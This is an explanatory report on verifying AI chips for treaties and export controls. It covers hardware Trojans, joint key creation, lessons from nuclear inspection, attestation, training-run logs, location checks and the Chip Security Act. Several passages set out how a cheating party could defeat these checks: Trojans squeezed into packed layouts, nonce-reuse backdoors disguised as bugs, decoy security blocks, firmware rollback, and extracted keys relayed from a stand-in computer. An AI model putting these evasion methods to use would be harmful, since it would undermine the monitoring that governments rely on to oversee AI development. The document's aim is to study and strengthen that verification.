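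Directly verifiable chips are therefore not necessarily slow, but one that an inspector can check today without damaging it will be much slower than a leading-edge AI chip. For some jobs this hardly matters. Huang says careful design at 22 or 28 nanometres allows clock speeds of around a gigahertz, and he expects security-conscious systems to keep their keys and encryption in a separate inspectable device attached to the main processor. He thinks such a device could handle about 10 gigabits per second. That is ample for keys and signed statements, but a trillion-byte AI model would take about 13 minutes to pass through it.

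## Building a chip that rivals can both trust

Nobody can yet examine a working leading-edge chip completely, so a Verifier who has to trust one needs to take part in making it. The maker first discloses the design, and both sides search it for backdoors and confirm that the layout matches it. They oversee manufacturing and take apart a sample of the finished chips. They then create each chip's secret key so that neither side controls it, and guard the chips until installation.

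The chip is only the lowest of several layers that the Verifier has to trust. Firmware runs on the chip, and above the firmware are an operating system and often a hypervisor, the program that lets several customers share one machine without seeing each other's data. Baker and colleagues set out four tasks for each layer, which this table simplifies:

| Layer | Disclose it | Show that it is genuine | Search it for flaws | Deal with flaws |
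|---|---|---|---|---|
| System software | Use open code or publish the company's own | Check it at start-up; use a trustworthy compiler | Proofs, attack teams and tests | Patch it or cancel its keys |
| Firmware | The same | The same, plus a scan of the memory that stores it | The same | Patch it; if it is permanent, treat the flaw as one in the hardware |
| Hardware | The same, or use a designer and factory that the Verifier trusts, or disclose in confidence | Take apart a random sample, oversee manufacture, or both | The same | Cancel its keys, stop using the chip, or verify by other means |

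Software built only for verification would be easier to trust than Linux because it could leave out most of the code. Linux has millions of lines, and people have found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years, while some open hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines. Firmware is harder because no earlier code can check the first piece that runs. If that piece is malicious, it can report that it is sound, so the Verifier may have to take a few chips apart and read the memory cells that store it. Factories often write this start-up code permanently into the chip, and Apple has had flaws in such code that it could not patch. Baker and colleagues rate every method of showing that the hardware is genuine as technically ambitious.

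### Opening the design and searching it

The Verifier needs the full description of the circuit, including the firmware, the test circuits and any blocks that the design house bought from other companies. Those companies would also have to agree to share their designs. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) gives rules for equipment that inspects nuclear weapons, and they suit chips too. Inspectors must be able to read all the source code, and the designers must document every feature and plan for inspection from the first concept. The equipment should also be simple. A whole GPU cannot meet that condition, but a small security block inside it might.

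Engineers from both sides then simulate the design and try to break it, but these tests would almost certainly miss a Trojan triggered by one particular 64-bit value. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a circuit has a stated property, covers every possible input. For example, the engineers might prove that the value in the key register can reach the chip's output only through the signing circuit. If a Trojan sends the key out by another route, the proof fails, even if nobody knows the value that triggers the Trojan.

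A proof covers only the properties that someone stated. The proof above would not rule out a key leaking through small changes in power use, because the logical description of a circuit does not include power use. Formal verification is also laborious and difficult for complex hardware, though Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the effort.

Harack and colleagues suggest two ways to organise the search for flaws. Engineers from the rival states could work together, as American and Soviet teams did on nuclear verification, or the designers could publish everything and pay a bounty for each flaw. If they pay only the first person to report a flaw, nobody gains by waiting. Publication would attract more scrutiny than even the United States and China could organise. But a Prover looking for a way round the system can read the design too. Baker and colleagues think it may be best to publish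 some details and keep others secret.

### From the design to the layout

The software that turns the approved design into a layout could add circuitry that isn't in the design. Equivalence checking is a better test for this than running the software again. It uses a program to prove that the finished netlist computes the same results as the original design, even if the cells are arranged differently. Chip companies already use commercial tools for this.

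The tools can miss an extra circuit that doesn't change the results, such as one that only wastes power, so the two sides also have to account for every cell. Starting from images of a finished chip is harder still. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned layout with the declared design as an open research problem.

Once both sides approve the layout, each can calculate a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit. If the file at the factory has the same hash, nobody changed it on the way. The factory then adjusts the shapes to compensate for distortions in printing, so the masks never match the file exactly, and inspectors have to check this adjustment as well.

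### Can a layout leave no room for a Trojan?

A design house could try to stop a dishonest factory from adding gates by packing the layout so tightly that no more fit. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) tested this defense in a contest lasting several months. Four teams totaling 23 chip designers defended the layouts of six cryptographic circuits against three expert attackers. The defenders spent about 3,240 hours and the attackers about 1,080.

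The circuits had about 9,700 to 264,000 cells, far fewer than an AI chip. They used a freely available academic model of a 7-nanometre process and were never manufactured. The attackers played dishonest engineers at the factory, who had the complete layout and knew which registers held secret data. They prepared 36 Trojans that leaked secrets, corrupted results or wasted power. Defended layouts had to obey the manufacturing rules and meet their timing limits. Neither side could use filler cells, which an attacker can remove.

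The defenders shrank the circuits, filled gaps with working cells and moved other cells to break up the remaining space. In the emptiest circuit, cells covered 53 per cent of the available space at the start and up to 88 per cent at the end. The winning team left no gap in that circuit of 20 or more adjacent free places, a threshold based on the size of a known Trojan. The attackers still inserted a Trojan that leaked secret data, without breaking any manufacturing rule. To make room, their software removed unnecessary cells and shrank oversized ones, then moved legitimate cells aside.

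With this approach the attackers got every Trojan into every defended layout, but most of the results broke rules that a factory would normally enforce. After the contest they improved their software and tried again on the three best teams' work. The improved software produced a layout without violations in 18 of 108 cases, up from one. In the other 90, someone would still have to correct manufacturing errors by hand. Each attempt took only tens of minutes.

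Tight packing therefore makes it harder for a factory to tamper with a chip, but doesn't prevent it. It may also help the laboratory that later takes the chip apart, because an attacker who has to move many legitimate cells leaves many differences from the approved layout. Puschner and colleagues found every added cell in their four chips, though those were made with processes older than 7 nanometres. The contest did not cover Trojans made by changing the doping, and it assumed that the designers were honest.

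### Watching the factory and sampling its chips

Inspectors could compare the masks with the approved data, seal them between uses, and record which machines processed each wafer. A leading-edge wafer spends months in production, so both sides would need permanent staff in the factory. Baker and colleagues treat this oversight and destructive sampling as methods the parties can use separately or together. Combining them could catch more tampering, because microscope images of a sampled chip can reveal an altered wire or an added cell but may miss a change in doping, which inspectors might find in the doping machines' records.

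For destructive sampling, Tolk recommends buying enough critical parts for the whole inspection scheme at once, preferably from a single production lot. Buying the treaty's chips this way would let one sample cover all of them, including the spares.

### Keys that neither side can copy

A Prover with a copy of a chip's secret key could sign false statements on an ordinary computer, and a Verifier with a copy could impersonate the chip. The manufacturer usually installs the key or designs the circuit that generates it, so both sides would have to trust the manufacturer.

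They can avoid this by creating the key jointly. The Prover enters a random number *a*, the Verifier enters another, *b*, and the chip generates a third, *c*. The chip then calculates

*k* = *a* ⊕ *b* ⊕ *c*,

where ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Someone who knows any two of the three numbers learns nothing about *k*. Even if the Prover has rigged the chip's random number generator and can predict *c*, it still lacks *b*. The chip derives its signing key from *k* and releases only the matching public key, which both sides enter in a register.

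A dishonest chip might ignore *b* and use a key that the Prover already knows. To detect this, the two sides can reveal all three numbers for the chips they have chosen to destroy and recalculate those chips' keys. A chip could also leak *k* later, so the procedure can be trusted only as far as the earlier inspection of the design and the silicon.

Firmware updates are a related problem. A chip normally accepts any update signed with its designer's key, so the designer could replace the approved firmware after the inspectors leave. Baker and colleagues say the parties need a secure way to cancel such keys. The parties could also require both sides to sign every update, but then either side could block an urgent repair.

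Harack and colleagues want an unbroken chain of custody through the supply chain, with inspectors present at installation. For some Blackwell dies, that chain would include the journey from Arizona to Taiwan. A chip that already has a registered key is easier to guard than a blank one, because a substitute without the key cannot answer a challenge correctly. This is a reason to create the keys before packaging. Seals and escorts would still be necessary, since an attacker might connect the genuine die to a fake chip and have the die answer the challenges.

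### Why a dishonest designer is worse than a dishonest factory

If the designer is honest, the Verifier can catch a dishonest factory by comparing sample chips with the designer's layout, since any difference is a sign of tampering. But a dishonest designer may have put the backdoor in the layout itself, and destroying more samples won't reveal it. The Verifier then has to work out what each part of the design is for and whether it belongs there.

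A backdoor can also be made to look like a mistake. One common kind of digital signature requires the chip to choose a new random number each time. If the chip uses the same number for two different messages, anyone who has both signatures can calculate the secret key. A designer could make this happen only after an unusual sequence of restarts, and call it a bug if someone noticed. The Verifier could insist on a repair but could not prove bad intent.

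The designer also normally supplies the reference values that the Verifier uses to check a chip's report of its firmware. A dishonest designer could supply values that match a malicious version. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover and Verifier create the reference values together, by simulating a correct start-up on a system that keeps the Prover's code confidential.

In a treaty between the United States and China, each side would probably distrust the other's chip designers. Research on hardware security is less helpful for this problem because it often assumes that the untrusted party is the manufacturer or assembly company. An American export control is easier, because the American government is the Verifier and may be willing to trust an American designer.

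### Open designs and the decoy problem

Two public projects have already made part of this disclosure. OpenTitan, which Google and its partners announced in 2019, publishes the design of a complete root-of-trust chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced in 2022, is a security block that companies can build into their own data-centre processors. It records which firmware the processor loads and signs a statement about that firmware. A Verifier could study either design without anyone having to reveal a secret.

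A public design does not guarantee that the manufactured chip matches it. OpenTitan uses the Ibex processor core, and Dorschel and colleagues built their Trojan for that core by swapping cells. Parts of the finished block also remain closed. A company that adopts Caliptra supplies its own memory, fuses and source of randomness, and foundries generally keep their cell libraries confidential.

Baker and colleagues warn that the block might also be a decoy. Suppose an AI chip contains a flawless copy of an open security block. The chip gives the block an approved version of the firmware, the block signs a statement about it, and the chip then runs a different version stored elsewhere. The signature is valid, and the statement accurately describes the firmware the block received.

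To rule this out, the Verifier has to show that the main processor cannot start until the block permits it and runs from the same memory that the block examined, and that no debugging port or second controller can change that memory afterwards. The inspectors therefore have to follow wires from the open block into the closed part of the chip. The maker has to disclose those connections too, but most of the chip stays secret.

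### Who would reveal the secrets?

Harack and colleagues doubt that jointly verifying advanced chips is politically feasible. Companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC keep their lead partly through trade secrets, and their governments would see losing those secrets as an economic and even a military risk. Both companies and at least two governments would have to agree, because inspecting the design would expose NVIDIA's secrets and watching production would expose TSMC's. American export controls already restrict the transfer of advanced chip technology to China.

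One option is for the maker to disclose only the security block and its connections, keeping the arithmetic circuits and most of the memory system confidential. This is probably the easiest option for a company to accept. It could support a claim about the chip's identity or firmware, but not a claim that the rest of the die contains no Trojan. A hidden circuit there could still leak data or perform work without the security block detecting it.

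The maker could instead disclose more of the design in confidence. A few inspectors might read it at the company's offices and leave without copies, though they would still remember what they saw. Or a program could check the design on a secure computer and report only whether it passed. Baker and colleagues point out that the Verifier must already have some other reason to trust that computer. The parties could use an older machine with simpler chips, but it would probably be too slow to check much more than a small block of the design.

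The parties could also protect the foundry's secrets by relying more on destructive sampling, which shows inspectors the finished chip but not how it was made. Chip companies and patent lawyers already pay laboratories to take competitors' products apart, so the structure of a chip on sale is not fully secret.

Baker and colleagues add that thieves have reportedly already taken a lot of information about leading AI chips, and that companies might benefit because customers would trust an inspected product more. These points are less persuasive. A stolen design may be a generation old, while a joint project would reveal the next one. A company could also win its customers' trust by showing the design to an auditor it chose instead of a rival state.

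Disclosing only the security block to a rival therefore seems achievable, but disclosing a complete leading-edge GPU does not, at least for now. Harack and colleagues note that if inspectors could verify production without learning its secrets, the parties could put verification features directly into the fastest chips.

### Nuclear inspectors had the same problem

Arms-control experts have spent decades trying to build instruments that rivals can both trust, and the simplest ones have worked best. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, and a plant at Votkinsk had assembled both. American inspectors installed an X-ray machine called CargoScan at the plant's gate, according to an official history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. It measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage, which was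 enough to tell the two types apart.

The two governments signed a memorandum on CargoScan and other inspection procedures in December 1989, two years after the treaty. When the scanner was ready, Soviet officials still objected to the storage of data on magnetic tape and the operating procedures, and questioned the safety of the X-rays. On 1 March 1990 they refused to put a missile through the scanner, and on 9 March two more missiles left the plant without a scan. According to the Federation of American Scientists, experts from both sides then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that kept the scanner effective. It was in use by the end of the month. Rivals who adopt a jointly made chip should expect similar arguments about what it records, and would be better off having them during a trial.

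Measuring a warhead is much harder than measuring a missile, because its radiation can reveal the design. An information barrier is a device that takes the sensitive measurement but displays only a pass or fail. The inspector has to know that the result is genuine, which Tolk calls authentication, and the host has to know that the device leaks nothing, which he calls certification. The physicist Alexander Glaser explains in Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that the inspector cannot simply accept the host's machine, because a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the machine display a pass whenever it likes. Tolk calls a feature that allows this a hidden switch and warns that performance tests will not find it.

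From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices in the Trilateral Initiative. They planned to confirm that a container held plutonium of the declared type and amount, without revealing the details. In VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a report on a seminar in Vienna, the former head of the IAEA's office for the project calls instrument authentication one of the unresolved problems. Nobody had found a way for one party to authenticate the equipment without making it less credible to the others. The project produced a method and a model agreement, but new governments in Washington and Moscow ended the project and never negotiated the use of either. Scientists continued the technical work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

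In 2007, Britain and Norway began jointly developing an information barrier that checks whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes is above an agreed threshold. The two governments' paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), describes tests on real plutonium in 2012 and on standard samples in 2014. The device worked in the laboratory, but the governments had not yet settled how to interpret its results on an unknown object in the field.

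A sound instrument may be of little help when inspectors don't know its surroundings, as a related exercise showed in 2010. British staff played the hosts at a British nuclear weapons site, and Norwegians played the inspectors. For security reasons, the hosts withheld the building plans and details of how the warhead containers were built. The inspectors could not judge whether the seals would hold or whether the hosts could fake a measurement, and they left without a workable inspection plan. A Verifier would face much the same difficulty with an open security block inside a closed chip.

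*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes that the host supply the hardware that handles the secret measurement and the inspector supply its firmware. Each side also provides its own unit for reading the non-secret result. The inspector still has to worry about a hidden switch in the hardware.

### A processor too old to be rigged

By 2019, nearly thirty years of work had produced no information barrier that satisfied both hosts and inspectors. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), Kütt and Glaser attributed this to complicated electronics and described a device they had built around an Apple IIe home computer. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the whole chip, worked out its circuit and built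 a large replica from separate transistors.

The chip's age is part of the argument for trusting it, because its designers could hardly have planned a backdoor for a warhead inspection that nobody had yet imagined. The chip is also so limited that hiding elaborate malicious software on it would be extremely difficult. The inspection program takes up only about 4,000 bytes.

The device counts gamma rays from a trusted reference object and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. It then measures the object under inspection and calculates

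χ² = Σ (*Mᵢ* − *Tᵢ*)² / *Tᵢ*,

where *Tᵢ* is the reference count in group *i* and *Mᵢ* is the new count. A small total means that the objects match. Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt source in place of a genuine warhead, and added a weak caesium source to represent a fake. They took 150 measurements of each, and the totals clearly separated the two. A measurement takes two or three minutes at the count rate they expect in a real inspection.

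*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) proposes a verification method that uses no digital hardware at any stage, so nobody has to authenticate any.

### Why AI chips are a harder case

NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has about 79 million times as many transistors as the 6502, which is adequate for a warhead inspection because the calculation is small. The Apple IIe needs about 50 microseconds to record one gamma ray. At that speed per byte, a trillion-byte AI model would take about 19 months to pass through a device. Old processors could still do slow jobs, such as comparing hashes, but could not inspect a data centre's traffic.

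The argument from age does not work for a new chip either, because everyone involved would know what the chip was for, and a dishonest designer would know what to sabotage. Tolk's advice to buy parts anonymously works for ordinary components with many buyers, but the manufacturer of a special treaty chip would know where the whole batch was going.

Other lessons from nuclear inspections apply almost unchanged. Designers should make the trusted part small and limit what it reports. The parties should also do destructive testing early. Tolk says inspectors cannot choose an instrument for laboratory testing once it has measured a sensitive object. Similarly, a Prover will not want a chip that has held its secret model to leave the building.

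*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that, with preparation, most foreseeable problems in checking AI hardware would be no harder than ones that nuclear treaties have already overcome. That preparation includes developing a secure, confidential and affordable way to verify that the hardware complies. That is a lot to require, because trust in the electronics is the part of warhead inspection that has gone unsolved the longest. The INF inspectors succeeded with a machine that took two simple measurements, and Harack and colleagues note that work on verification technology for the treaty had begun years before it was signed.

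## Features only the manufacturer can add, and who trusts them

AI chips on sale already contain some of the parts that a chip built jointly by rivals would need, though no two rivals have yet built one. Companies like NVIDIA added these parts to protect their customers' data, and American politicians now want to use them to catch smugglers. An outsider cannot add them to a finished chip and usually needs the manufacturer's help to use them, so anyone who relies on them also has to rely on the manufacturer.

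### Keys, secure boot and attestation

The most basic of these parts is the chip's own secret key, which the manufacturer can burn into microscopic fuses in the silicon. An inspector could attach a small security chip to a GPU's circuit board, but the security chip's signature would prove only that the security chip was present, and someone could later move it to another board. For AI chips without the right hardware, Shavit suggests permanently joining each one to a general-purpose processor that has it.

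Secure boot controls which firmware the chip will run. When the chip powers up, it runs a short program that nobody can change. This program checks whether the manufacturer has signed the next piece of firmware, and stops if the signature is missing or wrong. That piece then checks the one after it, and so on. The owner therefore cannot install its own firmware to falsify the chip's reports, and a regulator cannot install its own firmware unless the manufacturer signs it. NVIDIA has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards.

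Attestation combines the key with secure boot. As the chip starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of firmware it loads. The Verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs the hashes and the number together. An old response would contain a different number, so the Verifier knows that this one is new. The Verifier then compares the hashes with those of the approved firmware.

### A log of the chip's work

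Shavit's scheme for saving copies of the AI model held in a chip's memory depends on these features. The firmware briefly freezes the chip at random moments, sends a copy of the model to the owner's storage, and keeps a hash of it. The moments have to be random because a Prover who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just beforehand. An inspector later reads the hash and asks the Prover for the copy that matches it. The Prover also has to supply a transcript of the training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. The two sides then test whether the training described in the transcript would produce that copy, ideally without showing the Verifier the data. Shavit left parts of that test as open research problems.

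The Verifier can inspect a sample of the chips because a large training run uses thousands of them. If each chip saves a copy once every ten days on average, the chance that it saves at least one during a 30-day run is 1 − e^−3, or 95 per cent. Suppose a Prover owns 100,000 H100s and secretly trains a model with 10^25 operations within a month, which requires at least 3,800 of the chips. Shavit calculates that the Verifier would have a 90 per cent chance of catching the run if it inspected about 770 chips a year. It would have to inspect 24,300 a year to have the same chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which took about a thirtieth as much computing.

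Shavit also estimated that in a world with ten million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100, about 232 inspectors could catch runs of 10^25 operations anywhere. That is fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA employed in 2021. The estimate assumes that each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, which is easier if owners send the chips to a central site. The world now has about twice as many AI chips, so it would need roughly twice as many inspectors if those chips were as fast as the ones in the estimate.

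A Prover has several ways to defeat the log. If the manufacturer once signed firmware without a log, the Prover could reinstall it, so the chip has to refuse old versions. The Prover could also delay the firmware update until just before an inspection, so chips may need to attest to their firmware well in advance. An owner with unlimited physical access can eventually break the protections of almost any chip, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways that would be hard to hide, so Shavit kept physical inspection as a backstop.

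Some chips would also have to be exempt at first, because AI chips can do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish that work from training.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider set of features, following a 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Chips could sign reports about the amount of computing in a training run. Encrypted links between chips could show which ones are working together and limit the size of the group. A chip could report its location, or stop working without a current licence. The paper still lists protection against physical tampering by states as an open problem.

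### What new firmware can add to an old chip

O'Gara and colleagues point out that some of these features may need only new firmware or drivers, if the chip already has suitable security hardware. Roughly, the division is as follows:

| Function | What the silicon must already contain | What signed firmware can add later |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | A secret key unique to the chip | A program that answers challenges |
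| Secure boot | Permanent start-up code that checks signatures | Newer approved firmware |
| Attestation | The key, and start-up code that records what it loads | More detail in the signed statement |
| Activity log | The key, secure boot, and a way for firmware to read the chip's memory | The logging program |
| Location check | The key | A program that replies quickly |
| Operating licence | The key, secure boot, and probably a counter or clock that the owner cannot reset | The program that checks the licence |

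Adding a missing item from the middle column requires a new chip design, and data centres must then replace their old chips. An item in the right-hand column could arrive much sooner. For example, NVIDIA's H100 already has a secret key, so a location check would not require a new chip. James Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he did not think the update would be much work for NVIDIA (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

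### Measuring distance with a clock

In a location check by response delay, the trusted server is called a landmark. It times how long the chip takes to sign a random number and send it back, and then checks the signature. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the distance to the chip is therefore at most

*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 kilometres.

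The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. A round trip of 10 milliseconds over cable puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres, and usually much closer, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. The chip could be further away if a cheat used a radio link, since radio signals travel at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious Verifier would allow for 1,500 kilometres.

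Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in mainland China or on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. Confirming that a chip is in Japan is harder because Shanghai is only about 800 kilometres from Nagasaki. A landmark in Nagasaki would need a reply within about 8 milliseconds to rule out Shanghai, or about 5 if the signal might travel by radio. Satellite positioning is no substitute because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake.

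The owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so the chip can seem further away than it is but not nearer. A late reply may only mean that the network was busy, and no reply may mean that someone switched the server off. Neither proves that anyone has smuggled the chip, but either gives investigators a reason to visit.

Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond. Every tenth of a millisecond the chip spends calculating the signature adds 10 kilometres to the limit. The landmark also has to be close by. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500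 landmarks could give good accuracy around the world.

All of this depends on the key staying inside the GPU, because the clock measures the distance to whatever machine holds the key. A smuggler who extracted the key from a GPU in Malaysia could leave a cheap computer there to answer the challenges and ship the GPU to Shenzhen. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying GPUs by their physical characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests, and a registry would have to tell apart many thousands of chips of the same model.

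The check also cannot show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or helping train a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

### One reply, two Verifiers

If the landmark in Singapore gets its reply in 10 milliseconds, an American export official can conclude that the chip is in the region, unless the owner has extracted the key. She must also assume that NVIDIA has neither shared the key nor signed firmware that would reveal it. This is reasonable for her to assume, because NVIDIA is an American company and would be breaking American law if it helped the smugglers.

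Suppose a Chinese inspector uses the same method, under a treaty, to check the location of NVIDIA chips in an American data centre. The reply again takes 10 milliseconds and the signature is valid. But the American government might have persuaded NVIDIA to put the key into a different computer, so the inspector knows only that some machine with the key is nearby.

Activity logs have this weakness too. Shavit notes that a chipmaker and a Prover might together build a firmware backdoor that switches the log off. Rivals would need to design the hardware and create its keys jointly before they could both rely on the results, but Congress could consider requiring location checks for exports even without those steps.

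### The Chip Security Act

The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced that May, would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that leave the United States, so that officials could tell whether someone had diverted them. The original text allowed the mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes NVIDIA, publicly opposed the bill on 3 March 2026. It objected to mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that rushing them into law could undermine global trust in American chips (SIA 2026). The bill was less strict than "on-chip" suggests, since a physical measure outside the chip could also count.

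The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version later that month, by 42 votes to none according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main changes. The Commerce Department would have a year after the bill became law, instead of 180 days, to require a mechanism that was already feasible, and it could accept periodic audits at the buyer's site. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so these might not be compulsory until four years after the law passed. Companies would have to report any sign of tampering and any chip whose location they could not confirm.

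Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits don't have to be random or unannounced. This is a serious weakness if audits are the only mechanism, because an owner with enough warning could fill the racks with replicas, as the smugglers in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, cosponsors the bill. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, he said that NVIDIA's chips already contained much of the technology needed to track them, and independent experts agreed. In November 2026 he described his private discussions with NVIDIA to MIT Technology Review, in an article summarised by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). He said that NVIDIA's representatives never put anything in writing, but reacted to the bill's tracking requirements with "yeah, of course we can do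 this." NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account of an unrecorded conversation is not strong evidence by itself, but it fits what NVIDIA has done. In December 2025, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the company had privately demonstrated an optional software update that could indicate which country a GPU was in, using the chip's confidential computing features and measurements of communication delays. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, adds that working prototypes already run on H100s. "Potentially infeasible" is therefore a poor description of location checking, although it may suit some of the more ambitious features. "Untested" is fairer, because a prototype run by people who aren't trying to defeat it does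 not show how well the method would work against professional smugglers.

### CSET's assessment

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, takes a middle position, concluding that the United States could set up location checks at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". The checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but they have significant shortcomings that CSET thinks have received too little attention.

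Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the team judged each method by whether officials could verify its results, how accurate and secure it was, and whether they could repeat it. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. Inspections by video or mail, which other researchers have proposed as substitutes for visits, were not secure enough. The team then simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. CSET would still send inspectors to follow up on suspicious results.

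These results come from a model with uncertain inputs. Nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert, because the known cases include only smugglers who were caught. Tavenner cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

CSET also recommends that a single organisation know where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. This could be the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the chip designers or a trusted third party. A third party certified by BIS should run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest. NVIDIA would have one if it ran them, because it profits from sales that the system might show to be illegal.

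### NVIDIA's own requirement

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. It did not give a starting date. The software, which NVIDIA introduced in 2025, lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for BIS audits. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free.

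The announcement makes it harder for the industry to argue that nobody can build such a system, but the software covers only a little over 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter as many chips as smugglers are thought to have taken to China in two years. The arrangement also differs from the one CSET recommends. The customer, whose honesty is in question, runs a tool supplied by a company that wants to keep selling to it. A neocloud can use Fleet Intelligence to show that its chips are where they should be, but a dishonest one has more reason to look for a way around it. NVIDIA says it will also continue to visit customers' sites.

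Congress may soon require businesses to track their chips. On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of an annual defence bill that would do so, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the text takes language from the Chip Security Act. The House could vote on the bill within days.

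### China and the H20

The Chinese government sees the same features as a threat. At the end of July 2025, its cyber regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. According to a report quoted in Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, the regulator spoke of "serious security issues" and said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. According to heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*, NVIDIA replied that its chips had "no backdoors, no kill switches, no spyware" and called the idea of a kill switch an open invitation to disaster.

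The accusation combines two claims, that the H20 can report its location and that it can be shut down remotely. The H20 is closely related to the H100, so it probably had most of what a location check needs, but a chip that could respond to a landmark does not report its location until someone installs software for that purpose. The claim about remote shutdown is more serious, and the regulator's statement gives no technical evidence for it. NVIDIA's denial is equally hard to check, because confirming it means showing that a function does not exist. Even a perfect examination of the chip would leave doubt, because NVIDIA could add a shutdown function later in a signed update.

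American officials and researchers have given China some reason to worry about later updates. Within a week of the meeting, a senior American official said that the US government was discussing software or physical changes to chips to make them easier to track (Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025)). O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could help the United States deactivate chips that end up in countries under export controls. According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Remote control of exported chips is therefore a real policy proposal, though none of this is evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

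A feature meant only for monitoring can also let someone stop a chip. In one version of Shavit's log, the chip sends each signed hash to a central server and cannot resume work until the server acknowledges it, so whoever runs the server could halt the chip by not replying. The version that stores the hashes on the chip avoids this, but an inspector then has to visit the chip or have it sent to her.

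The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities, because they need only a software update. This is a good answer to someone who fears a new hardware flaw, but it will be less reassuring to a Chinese buyer who distrusts NVIDIA's updates. SIA's warning about trust in American chips is therefore more persuasive than its doubts about feasibility, although the H20 dispute began before Congress had required anything.

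A buyer can reduce the risk of a remote shutdown by keeping its chips off the internet and refusing updates. The chips then cannot respond to a landmark server, and if they need a licence, they will still stop working when it expires.

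## Verifying with simpler devices placed around untrusted chips

A Chinese inspector who distrusts NVIDIA's keys and firmware could still check how a data centre uses NVIDIA's chips. Assuming the chips might contain backdoors, she would use separate equipment to monitor the data and power going in and out of them. This equipment has much less to do than an AI chip, so it can be slower, simpler and easier to inspect.

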